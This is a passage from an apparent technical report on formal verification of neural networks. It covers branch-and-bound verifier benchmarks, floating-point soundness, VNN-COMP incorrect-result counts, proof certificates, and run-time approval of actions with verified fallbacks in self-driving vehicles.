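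| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Not refuted by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |
| All | 334 | 351 | 347 | 366 | 426 |

β-CROWN left 92 queries undecided, and the combination of cuts and clipping proved 32 of them. BICCOS proved 121 cifar100 properties here but 125 in its own paper, so a gain of two or three queries may not survive a change of hardware or settings.

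### Reusing work from earlier queries

A system that checks actions repeatedly runs many similar queries on the same network. The verifier can store the leaves it has proved, with their bounds, or the conflicts it has learned. A conflict is a combination of ReLU states that no counterexample can have, such as ReLUs 1 and 3 both being inactive. When a later search reaches a stored combination, it can discard the branch without computing a bound.

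Elsaleh and colleagues' condition for reuse, that the new query's inputs and unacceptable outputs both lie inside the old ones, is easy to break without noticing. These are the common cases:

| Change since the earlier query | Stored lower bounds | Stored conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller input set | Valid | Valid |
| Lower threshold | Valid | Valid |
| Higher threshold | Valid, but some leaves may need more work | Need a new proof |
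| Input set partly outside the old one | Valid only where the sets overlap | Valid only where the sets overlap |
| Different output property | Not valid | Valid only if no input at all produces the combination |
| Retrained network | Not valid | Not valid |

A controller often faces the fourth case, because its input box moves with each sensor reading. If the old query covered x₁ from 0 to 0.4 and the new one covers 0.1 to 0.5, the stored facts don't cover the part from 0.4 to 0.5. The controller could instead verify a larger box from 0 to 0.6 and reuse the results for every smaller box inside it. But the property is harder to prove over the larger box, which may contain counterexamples that the smaller ones do not.

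Zhang and colleagues describe earlier methods that use the old network's search tree to predict which subproblems of the retrained network will need splitting. The verifier must compute every bound again, so a bad prediction wastes time but does not make a proof unsound.

The measured benefit of reuse is modest so far. Elsaleh and colleagues' search for the largest safe perturbation suits reuse well because it makes a long series of closely related queries about each image. Even there, reuse gave a precise answer for only 25 more images in 1,000.

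A large store can slow the search, because the verifier has to compare each subproblem with the stored conflicts. If computing a bound takes a millisecond and each comparison takes a microsecond, 1,000 conflicts double the time per subproblem. The conflicts must then remove at least half of the bound computations to avoid slowing the search overall. Short conflicts are better to keep, because one that names two ReLUs excludes every branch that a longer conflict containing the same two would exclude, as well as others.

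Reusing stored leaves can also waste time. A large box may have needed 10,000 leaves even though a small box inside it needs only a single pass. The verifier should try that pass first and use the stored leaves only if it fails.

### Training the network to be easier to verify

Two networks can be equally safe but differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The two-ReLU network has a worst-case margin of 0.5, but interval propagation gives a lower bound of −1.5. A network with the margin 2.5 − 2·max(0, x₁) has the same worst-case margin, and interval propagation computes this value exactly.

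Interval-based training steers a network towards the second kind. For each training example, it computes interval bounds on the network's outputs over a box around the input, then adjusts the weights to improve the worst score difference those bounds allow. Set-based training does the same with tighter sets, such as zonotopes, and also penalises large output sets. Because its sets are tighter, it would penalise the two-ReLU network less for looseness that comes only from the bounding method.

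Making a network easier to verify usually lowers its accuracy. The easily verified network above ignores x₂. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, its margin is 2.5, whereas the original's is 1.5. If the task depends on x₂, the simpler network will get some cases wrong. Training against loose bounds pushes a network towards such simplifications even where the true worst case does not require them.

Comparisons of adversarially trained networks, which learn from perturbed inputs found by an attack, also suggest how much training matters. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks from Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, with perturbations of up to 2/255. Judging by their names, the networks cover two architectures, each trained in two ways.

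| Network | Withstood attacks | Proved by β-CROWN | Proved with cuts and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 50.0% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 53.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 65.0% | 47.0% | 51.5% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 63.5% | 55.0% | 60.5% |

For CNN-B-Adv, the better verifier added 4.5 percentage points. Switching to CNN-B-Adv-4 with the same verifier added 8 points and cut the average time per proof from 8.25 to 2.91 seconds. In both pairs, the network that withstood more attacks was harder to verify, so resistance to attacks is a poor guide to how easy a network is to verify.

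The CORA benchmark in VNN-COMP directly compares standard, interval-based and set-based training under short time limits. Its results need to be broken down by training method, because a verifier that solves 60% of the queries overall could have solved 90% for one method and 30% for another. Refutations also need to be counted separately, because many real violations can make a network's queries look easy to solve.

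The comparison should also include accuracy. One network might classify 95% of inputs correctly, with 40% proved correct and robust by the deadline, while another reaches 88% and 70%. The system can accept more actions with the second network. However, that network misclassifies 12% of ordinary inputs rather than 5%, which matters if the system ever acts without a proof.

### What to try first, and how to measure it

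The changes that cost least at run time should come first:

1. Turn on relaxed clipping. It needs little computation and keeps the network as it is.
2. Reuse earlier results if successive queries lie inside one another, with a limit on the size of the store.
3. Split the leaf with the lowest bound first if a partial bound could justify a more cautious action. If most failed queries turn out to be false, search for counterexamples first.
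4. Add complete clipping, cuts or BMINER if queries still time out after many splits.
5. Retrain the network if the quick bounds remain far below the threshold. The new network needs fresh tests of accuracy and fresh proofs.

Settings can be compared by running each one on queries collected from real operation, using the deployment hardware and the real deadline. The measure is the share of all queries whose lower bound exceeds the acceptance threshold in time. Timeouts stay in the total, and refutations do not count as successes.

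The mean time per proof can rise even when a verifier finishes more proofs. When Zhou, Chavez and colleagues added clipping to BICCOS on oval22, the number of proofs rose from 25 to 27 and the mean time rose from 32 to 46 seconds. Newly proved queries tend to be slow, so they raise the mean. The mean can also fall without any more proofs finishing on time. Cutting a proof from 100 seconds to 50 lowers the mean, but the proof still misses a one-second deadline.

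The experiments on search order and BMINER allowed 1,000 seconds per query, and those on cuts and clipping for image classifiers mostly allowed 100 to 300 seconds. A method that spends its first few seconds growing extra trees or collecting cuts could perform well at those limits but prove less than plain CROWN within one second.

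## Checking that a reported bound is sound in practice

A user who accepts an action because L exceeds T relies on L being a true lower bound. The proof that branch and bound is sound relies on exact arithmetic and a program without bugs. Real verifiers round numbers and can contain bugs, and the deployed network may compute slightly different outputs from the network they checked. Any of these can make a false property look proved, and a longer time budget does not prevent this.

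### Rounding inside the verifier

The main machine-learning libraries use 32-bit floating-point numbers by default, which hold about seven significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring values are about 0.00000012 apart, and the computer normally rounds each result to the nearest one. This is enough to produce a false proof in a very small network. Let the margin be

margin = 1.00000012 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄

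with x₀ between 0 and 1 and the other four inputs between 0 and 0.00000005. The margin is lowest when all five inputs are at their maximum. The inputs then add up to 1.0000002, so the worst-case margin is −0.00000008 and the property is false.

Suppose the verifier adds the five maximum values, starting with the 1. The sum of 1 and 0.00000005 is closer to 1 than to the next available value, so it rounds back to 1. The same happens for the other three inputs. The verifier therefore subtracts 1 instead of 1.0000002 and reports a lower bound of about 0.0000001. The rounding error, 0.0000002, is larger than the reported bound.

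Changing the order of the additions reverses the verdict. Adding the four small values first gives 0.0000002, and adding 1 then gives 1.00000024 after rounding, so the lower bound becomes −0.00000012. GPUs often add numbers in a different order from CPUs, so the same verifier can give different answers on the two.

Rounding errors grow with the size of the network. For a sum of n terms, a standard worst-case estimate is n × 0.00000006 × the sum of the terms' absolute values. In a network with 784 inputs of at most 1 and later layers of 100 units, the absolute values of each unit's weights might add up to 10. The estimate is then about 0.0005 after one layer, 0.005 after two, 0.06 after three and 0.65 after four, because each layer can multiply the error it receives by 10. Actual errors are usually far smaller because they partly cancel, but a bound of 0.0000001 for this network would be meaningless.

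Branch and bound is especially likely to produce bounds very close to zero, because it discards a subproblem as soon as its bound rises above zero. Suppose a proof has 10,000 leaves whose bounds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. On average, one of them will be below 0.00001, and if that bound is wrong, the whole proof fails. A single pass that gives a bound of 0.1 is quicker and much less exposed to rounding error.

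Low-precision arithmetic can help a verifier meet a short deadline, but it increases rounding error. BFloat16, a 16-bit format from Google, can introduce a relative error of about 0.4% in a single operation. A verifier can use it to choose which ReLU to split, since a bad choice only wastes time, but should compute the bound in higher precision.

### When the deployed network computes something different

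Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors may prove a property that the deployed network doesn't have. The tools in VNN-COMP are supposed to reason about a network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the SoftSign activation, x/(|x| + 1). In real arithmetic, this function never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The true value rises by about 0.00000001, but rounding in the denominator and the division turns this into a fall of 0.00000006. A correct proof that SoftSign never decreases in real arithmetic therefore doesn't hold for the 32-bit program.

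Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, the format used in VNN-COMP, does not necessarily fix the order of arithmetic operations, so the same network file can give different outputs on different platforms. The results of functions such as tanh also depend on the mathematical library. Citing earlier work, they state that these differences are large enough to invalidate many of neural network verifiers' proofs.

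Translating competition networks into C also changed some verdicts. For two of 208 properties with known counterexamples, none of the counterexamples still worked in the C program. The translation removed violations here, but it could equally introduce violations of properties that a verifier has proved.

One response is to verify the C program itself, using tools that follow its rounding exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 programs, from single activation functions to whole networks, with known answers. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one definite answer in five was wrong. These are general software verifiers, not the tools used in VNN-COMP, so the error rate does not apply to α,β-CROWN or PyRAT. The tools also could not reliably handle more than one layer at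 a time. For now, they cannot replace a neural network verifier, even without a short deadline.

A network with a single input can instead be tested exhaustively. Manino and colleagues ran some of theirs on every 32-bit floating-point number between −2 and 3, about 2.1 billion values. This proves what the program does on that machine for those inputs, without a verifier. Two inputs would give more than 4 × 10¹⁸ combinations, too many to test.

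### Programming errors

Competition results can expose bugs in verifiers, but only where someone knows the right answer or finds a counterexample. The SAT ReLU benchmark supplies known answers by turning 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples in some of its properties where the usual gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find them. The 2026 version has 60 queries and an average limit of 150 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

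| Verifier | Accepted proofs | Accepted counterexamples | Incorrect results | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |

At least 45 of the 60 properties are false, but SuperSimple's standard gradient search found no counterexample to any of them. SuperSimple correctly returned "unknown" when its bounds were also inconclusive. A system that accepted an action whenever a quick search found no counterexample could have accepted an action in all 45 cases.

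The 14 proofs are probably correct, since five tools each reported 14 and nobody refuted them. α,β-CROWN's high score on this benchmark calls for some caution because its own team proposed the benchmark. Vibecheck's result is more surprising because its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It had no incorrect results in the whole regular track, which is encouraging but does not prove its code correct.

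An "incorrect result" can be either a false proof or an invalid counterexample. The difference matters to someone who acts on proofs, because a false proof may approve a dangerous action, whereas a false refutation only blocks a safe one. The 2026 totals for the regular track combine the two:

| Verifier | Incorrect results | Where they arose |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
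| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on Dist Shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer attributes many of its 955 incorrect results to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs. The other totals are also too coarse to give a rate of false proofs for each tool.

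Some false proofs may go unnoticed because no tool finds a counterexample. On the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. The scoring accepted all of ACT's answers, and ACT may have a better method for these networks. But the benchmark's creators had removed nearly all the queries for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's surprising lead needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

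### How a tiny tolerance changed the count

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is valid. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once requiring a violation on the evaluation machine and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by no more than 0.000001. The table shows the effect on the regular track.

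| Verifier | Accepted proofs, no tolerance | Accepted proofs, small tolerance | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
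| All | 7,554 | 7,121 | 62 | 495 |

The tolerance raised the number of incorrect results from 62 to 495. Each tool's increase equals the number of proofs it lost, so the entire change came from claimed proofs that the scoring no longer accepted. SobolBox accounts for 382 of the 433 additional incorrect results. It estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its developers acknowledge that its "unsat" answers are not sound.

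NNV lost 19 proofs, or 2.5% of its total. One of its methods uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives only probabilistic guarantees, but its other methods aim for proofs. The competition records both kinds of result as "unsat", so it is unclear from the totals whether the probabilistic method caused the losses. Anyone using a tool that combines the two should turn off the probabilistic method or record which method produced each answer.

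Neither 62 nor 495 is the true number of false proofs, because scoring without a tolerance can miss a false proof if the violation disappears on the evaluation machine. Adding a tolerance can penalise a correct proof. For example, if the worst-case margin is 0.0000005, a verifier can correctly prove that it is positive, but the input that attains it counts as a violation under a tolerance of 0.000001.

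For this reason, Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted input set, and it can overturn another tool's proof only if the network's output also violates the property exactly. If the output is only within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool loses any. The reference output is also calculated with rounding, so cases extremely close to the boundary remain ambiguous. A user can avoid most of that ambiguity by requiring a margin well above zero.

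### A safety allowance

The simplest protection is to raise the acceptance threshold. Let e₁ be the most by which rounding could have raised the reported bound, and let e₂ be the most by which the deployed network's margin could fall below its value in exact arithmetic. The user then accepts only if

L > T + e₁ + e₂

The exact worst-case margin is at least L − e₁, so the deployed network's margin is at least L − e₁ − e₂, which is above T. If e₁ and e₂ are both 0.0005 and T is 0, the user needs a bound above 0.001. A bound of 0.0000001 fails this test, and a bound of 0.1 passes easily.

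If the user calculates the allowance in advance, it adds no step to each query. It can still lengthen the search, because the verifier has to raise every leaf's bound above the higher threshold. It also makes some true properties impossible to accept. With T = 0 and an allowance of 0.001, the verifier cannot accept a property whose worst-case margin is 0.0008, however long it runs.

Choosing a valid allowance is harder than applying it. Running both versions of the network on a million inputs shows typical differences but doesn't give an upper limit. The worst-case estimate gives an upper limit, but in the earlier example it was already 0.65 after four layers. Calculating the bound with 64-bit numbers reduces the worst-case estimate for the verifier to about 0.000000001, but it can take much longer on GPUs designed for 32-bit work. It also doesn't reduce e₂ if the deployed network still uses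 32 bits.

### Outward rounding

A verifier can also round the lower end of every range down and the upper end up, so the computed range always contains the exact one. In the five-input example, rounding each addition up gives a total of 1.00000048 instead of the exact 1.0000002. The lower bound becomes −0.00000036, which is looser than the true −0.00000008 but no longer produces a false proof.

Controlling the direction of rounding makes verification slower, because standard GPU routines for multiplying large matrices generally don't let the user choose it. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for its analysis on CPUs and offer GPU calculation separately, as a way to handle larger networks. A user who turns on the GPU to meet a deadline should therefore check whether the soundness guarantee still applies.

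The search for good slopes and multipliers in α-CROWN or β-CROWN doesn't need outward rounding, because all permitted values give valid bounds. The verifier can search with ordinary rounding and then repeat only the final calculation with outward rounding. If the search takes 20 passes and the pass with outward rounding takes ten times as long as an ordinary one, this adds 50% to the search time. The ranges of the hidden units also have to be sound, which adds more work. If all the leaves share ranges computed at the start, the verifier needs to check those only once.

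Outward rounding keeps the bound sound for the network evaluated in exact arithmetic. The deployed network is also subject to rounding error, so the bound needs an allowance for that error unless the verifier already models it.

### A second verifier and cheaper cross-checks

Two verifiers can run at the same time on separate hardware. If the user requires both to prove the property, the user has to wait for the slower one, and fewer actions are accepted. On the cifar100 benchmark in 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and PyRAT proved 88, so requiring both would have excluded at least 39 of the properties α,β-CROWN proved. Vibecheck proved 125, so using it as the second verifier could have excluded as few as two.

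When two verifiers report different lower bounds on the same quantity, the user can keep the larger one if both verifiers are certainly sound. If one might be faulty, only the smaller bound is safe, because it holds as long as at least one verifier is right.

The second verifier should also share as little code as possible with the first. SuperSimple would be a poor check on α,β-CROWN because both use the auto_LiRPA bound-propagation library, and a bug there could produce the same false proof in both. PyRAT uses zonotopes and has a separate codebase, but it could still misread the same ambiguous property file.

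Some checks take almost no time. A sound lower bound cannot exceed the margin at any input in the set, so a verifier that reports L = 0.2 has a bug if one of those inputs gives 0.1, unless rounding explains the difference. ACT applies the same idea inside the network by running sample inputs and checking that the intermediate values fall within its computed ranges. These tests can run on partial results at any time and can reveal a large error, but passing them does not prove that the bounds are correct.

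### Certificates for finished and unfinished proofs

A proof certificate records enough of the verifier's reasoning for a small, separate program to check it. The checker doesn't have to search for good splits or slopes, so it can be much simpler than the verifier, and the user only has to trust the checker. For branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds, the certificate can contain the tree of splits, the ranges of the hidden units, and the lines and multipliers used in each leaf. The checker then confirms that:

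1. the tree starts with the whole input set
2. every split includes both cases
3. the hidden ranges are valid, and every line lies on the correct side of its ReLU
4. each leaf's bound follows from its lines and multipliers

Checking an upper line takes only two comparisons, one at each end of the range, because the ReLU is convex. The verifier can therefore round the line's slope and height, as long as the line still passes both comparisons. Every finite floating-point weight is an exact fraction, so the checker can do the remaining calculations in exact arithmetic.

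A certificate of this kind can also prove a partial bound. The checker calculates a valid lower bound for each leaf and takes the smallest, whether or not it is above zero. After the first split of the two-ReLU network, for example, the certificate would prove the overall bound of −0.5. A program that writes certificates only for "unsat" answers would not write one here, even though it has the necessary information. If the threshold is put into the query beforehand, a run whose bound exceeds the threshold ends in "unsat", so the program does write a certificate.

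Methods that speed up the search can make the certificate longer. If the verifier used a cut to discard a branch, the certificate must also include the proof that justified the cut. If clipping removed part of the input set, the certificate must include the linear bound that proved the property there.

The checker needs one careful calculation per leaf, whereas β-CROWN typically makes 20 passes to find the values. But exact arithmetic is much slower, and the certificate can be large. The earlier example with ten copies of the two-ReLU network ends with 59,049 leaves, so storing one slope per leaf for each of its 20 ReLUs takes about 1.2 million numbers. A network with 6,756 unstable ReLUs and the same number of leaves would need up to 400 million.

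VNN-COMP does not yet require proof certificates for "unsat" answers, which Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both describe as a longer-term goal. Until a verifier provides them, its user has to trust the whole program. If a certificate takes too long to check before an action, the user can check it afterwards. This cannot undo a wrong decision, but it can reveal a faulty verifier before the next decision.

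## Using a verifier to approve actions at run time

A vehicle or robot that makes several decisions a second cannot wait for a long search to finish. If it uses a verifier to approve its actions, the verifier may have only a few hundredths of a second for each decision, and the system needs a safe fallback action for when that time runs out.

### One decision cycle

A planner, which may itself be a neural network, proposes an action. The system then takes these steps:

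1. Predict the set of states in which the action will take effect.
2. Compute a first lower bound on the margin over that set.
3. If the bound is too low, refine it until the deadline.
4. If the bound exceeds the acceptance threshold, including the allowance for rounding, carry out the action.
5. Otherwise, carry out a fallback that an earlier cycle has already proved safe.

The prediction in step 1 has to include whatever changes while the verifier runs. Suppose a sensor measures an obstacle 50 metres ahead, with an error of up to 0.5 metres, and the gap is closing at 10 to 12 metres per second. The verifier has 0.1 seconds to run, and the action then lasts another 0.1 seconds. When the action starts, the gap is between 48.3 and 49.5 metres. If the closing speed stays in the same range, the gap could be as small as 47.1 metres when the action ends. The query must therefore cover gaps from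 47.1 to 49.5 metres, a range that does not include the measured value of 50.

A longer budget makes the query harder. With 1 second for verification, the gap at the start of the action could be anywhere from 37.5 to 40.5 metres, a range of 3 metres instead of 1.2. The verifier has more time to tighten its bound but a larger set to cover, so beyond some point extra time can reduce the chance of a proof.

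In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff say that verifying a vehicle's plans while it drives requires anytime algorithms, because the surroundings and the time available keep changing. Their framework can also check several candidate plans and return the best one it has verified. So if the verifier rejects an action and there is time left, the system can check a more cautious one before resorting to the fallback.

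### When running the network is enough

If the network's input is known exactly, one run gives its output, and there is nothing to prove.

A proof is needed when the true state may differ from the sensor reading. Running an ACAS Xu network once gives its advice for an intruder at 300 feet, but the intruder may actually be anywhere between 290 and 310 feet. To show that the same advice holds at every distance in that range, the verifier has to bound the margin over all of them.

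Checking future decisions also requires a proof. A controller that acts ten times a second will run 50 times over the next five seconds, on states that depend on its own earlier outputs and on what others do. Those states aren't known yet, so a verifier can only compute a set that contains them, find the range of outputs the network could produce on that set, and use those outputs to compute the next set. This is called closed-loop verification, and it requires modeling the vehicle's motion as well as the network.

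### The fallback needs its own proof

When the verifier times out, the system stays safe only if the fallback action is safe from its current state. Braking, for example, is not always a safe fallback. A car travelling at 13.9 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour) that takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 4 metres per second every second needs about 28 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle is 25 metres ahead when the verifier times out, braking will not prevent a collision.

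The system therefore has to secure a fallback before it needs one. Pek and Althoff do this by induction in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. The car starts at a standstill, where the fallback is to stay put. In each cycle, the system accepts a new plan only if it consists of a safe first part followed by a verified emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. If the check fails or runs out of time, the car continues with the plan from the previous cycle, which includes its own emergency manoeuvre. So if the car has a safe plan in one cycle, it also has one in the next.

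The final state has to be safe indefinitely, because a new plan may never replace the fallback. For a car, this can mean stopping in a permitted place. An aircraft needs something like a holding pattern in clear airspace.

The argument also holds if the computer running the verifier fails, because Pek and colleagues keep the last verified manoeuvre in redundant memory, so the car can still carry it out. The argument does not cover false proofs, which could put an unsafe manoeuvre in that memory.

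The verifier rejects more actions when the fallback brakes gently. Slowing from 13.9 metres per second to a stop takes about 7 seconds at 2 metres per second squared and 3.5 seconds at 4. The system has to predict where other vehicles could be for that whole time, and the predicted regions keep growing until they block the road. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) therefore uses a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared as a compromise between comfort and avoiding excessive caution.

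### Designs that already work this way

Control engineers have long used this arrangement, which they call the Simplex architecture. A capable but unproven controller normally runs the system, while a simpler, trusted controller stands by. A switch hands control to the trusted controller before the system leaves the region where that controller can keep it safe. Provably safe reinforcement learning applies the same idea to learned policies by restricting the policy to safe actions or replacing unsafe actions with safe ones.

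Several designs for self-driving cars follow the same pattern. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses a "Supervisor" built to the strictest automotive safety level to oversee driving software that does not meet that level. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour supplies a planned path and a fail-safe path, and a verifier checks the fail-safe path against every position that other road users could reach.

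Pek and Althoff, who provide the most detailed measurements, tested their method in 127 driving experiments with a BMW. In one, they connected it to a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and made the car swerve from side to side. The car accelerated towards a dummy vehicle, then switched to its emergency manoeuvre and stopped before reaching it.

To find out how often the fallback would take over in ordinary traffic, they recorded four drives by a human along a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran the checks afterwards. Predicting the other road users took 20.1 milliseconds on average, and planning the emergency manoeuvre took 16.1. The total of 36.2 milliseconds fits within a 50-millisecond cycle, but the average does not show how often the computation would take longer than that.

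In the drive with the most interventions, the method rejected 101 of 6,157 plans, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each one:

| Cause of the rejection | Number | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
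| Solver failed to find a manoeuvre | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

Just over half of the rejections were unnecessary. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Of these rejections, only the 14 solver failures resemble a verifier's "unknown" result. Better rules and maps could prevent the other 40, but a longer time budget would not.

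*Security software for autonomous vehicles*, TUM's account of related work by the same group, quotes Althoff as saying that simulations showed no loss of driving performance. The drives near Munich support the more modest claim that interventions were rare and mostly short. That evidence is limited because the human kept driving after each rejection. If the fallback had taken over, the traffic situations that followed would have been different.

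These times are for comparing the planned path with the regions that other road users could occupy, not for verifying a neural network. The method doesn't analyze the planner, so it can approve the output of a network of any size in the same time.

### How often the fallback takes over

A share of proofs that looks high can still mean frequent interruptions. Suppose a verifier proves 95.4% of queries in time and each result is independent of the others. The chance of 100 consecutive decisions without a fallback is

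0.954¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.009, or about 0.9%

At ten decisions a second, the system would therefore almost never run for ten seconds without an interruption. It would need to prove about 99.99% of queries in time to have a 99% chance of making 100 decisions in a row without one.

In practice, the results are correlated. Successive decisions involve nearly the same state and nearly the same part of the network, so a query that times out is likely to be followed by another that does. Suppose the same 4.6% of failures come in a single block of 46 in every 1,000 decisions. A stretch of 100 decisions overlaps that block from 145 of the 1,000 starting points, so about 85% of such stretches never use the fallback. But each interruption now lasts 4.6 seconds, long enough to bring the car in the braking example to a stop.

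Rejections clustered in this way on the drive near Munich. All seven rejections caused by a vehicle leaving the map came from one incident. The longest unnecessary intervention lasted 1.75 seconds, or about seven rejections in a row at roughly four checks a second. If rejections were independent and occurred at a rate of 1.64%, a run of seven would occur about once in 500 million such drives.

Hard queries may also cluster where a fallback is least welcome. When the proposed action is only just acceptable, for example in a tight gap, the worst-case margin is small, and the verifier has to remove nearly all the error in its approximation before the bound passes the threshold. Developers should therefore record the length of each series of fallbacks and the situation in which it began, as well as the average fallback rate.

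### Closed-loop proofs and the control cycle

Competition results are a poor guide to what a verifier can prove within a control cycle. The SoundnessBench queries in VNN-COMP 2026 had an average limit of 150 seconds, which is as long as 3,000 cycles of 50 milliseconds. VNN-COMP queries also mostly concern a single run of a network, while a controller runs its network repeatedly.

ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition for tools that verify complete control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers, all run on the same hardware. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools needed for a proof. It omits the fourth tool, immrax, because immrax treats the controller as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

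| System | Time between decisions | Period the proof covers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft climb advisories, easiest case | 1 s | 10 s | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Cart with rotating arm, sigmoid network | 0.5 s | 5 s | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| Cruise control | 0.1 s | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 0.05 s | 1 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Attitude control | 0.1 s | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
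| Robot navigation, standard training | 0.2 s | 6 s | 412 | 135 | No proof |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 0.2 s | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 0.1 s | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | No proof |

The aircraft benchmark was the only one on which all three tools finished within the time between two decisions. On the cart, only JuliaReach finished in time. The networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. For the navigation robot, CORA proved the property 181 times faster for the network trained on sets of inputs than for the one with standard training.

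These queries are harder than those a run-time check needs. In the cruise-control benchmark, the lead car may start anywhere within a 20-metre range, and a sensor would usually give a narrower range. But using a smaller set of starting states does not always make verification fast enough. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor property for the full set. It succeeded when each range was cut to 1% of its width, but took about 10 seconds, or 100 control periods.

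A verified fallback helps more because it shortens the period the proof has to cover. The system only needs to prove that the next action is safe and leads to a state from which the fallback works. It doesn't have to verify the network's next 50 decisions, because the fallback can replace the network at any of them.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch and bound to the whole control system. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, joins copies of the controller and the equations of motion, one for each time step, into a single graph. It bounds the result as α-CROWN does, then splits either a neuron in one of the controller copies or the range of a state at any time step. With the same number of splits, allowing splits at later time steps made the final set of states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

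CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, eight of them with a true property. It proved six of the eight, taking from 0.5 seconds for cruise control to 865 seconds for the navigation robot with standard training. It was inconclusive on the quadrotor and on a spacecraft-docking problem. CORA, the closest competitor, was faster on three of the six (the two navigation controllers and a unicycle). The tests replaced continuous motion with a sequence of fixed steps, so the proofs apply to that simplified model and not directly to the physical system.

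Even the easiest proof takes half a second, which is five control periods. On this evidence, current closed-loop verifiers are mainly useful before deployment. In a 50-millisecond cycle, a system can realistically run one or a few bound-propagation passes on a small network.

### Proving offline and looking up online

Much of the proof can be finished before the system starts. The simplest way is to divide the possible states into cells, spend hours or days proving which actions are safe in each one, and store the results in a table. At run time, the system finds the cell that contains its current state and checks whether the table lists the proposed action as safe there. If measurement error means the state could be in any of several cells, the action must be listed as safe in all of them.

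The table grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into 20 ranges gives 3.2 million cells. At 0.1 seconds per proof, one computer could check them all in less than four days. Twelve inputs would give 4 × 10¹⁵ cells, far too many to check. A retrained network also needs a new table.

A Lyapunov function can replace the table with a single formula. It assigns each state a number V, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. As Li and colleagues explain, a verifier can check offline that the controller always reduces V in a given region:

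V(next state) < V(current state), for every state in the region except the target

Suppose the region contains every state with V at most 1, and the verifier has also proved that the next state never leaves the region. If the system starts with V = 0.8, V then stays below 1 as long as the model of the system's motion is correct. At run time, the system only needs to check that V is at most 1. If the state is uncertain, it needs an upper bound on V over a small box of possible states, which may take only one pass.

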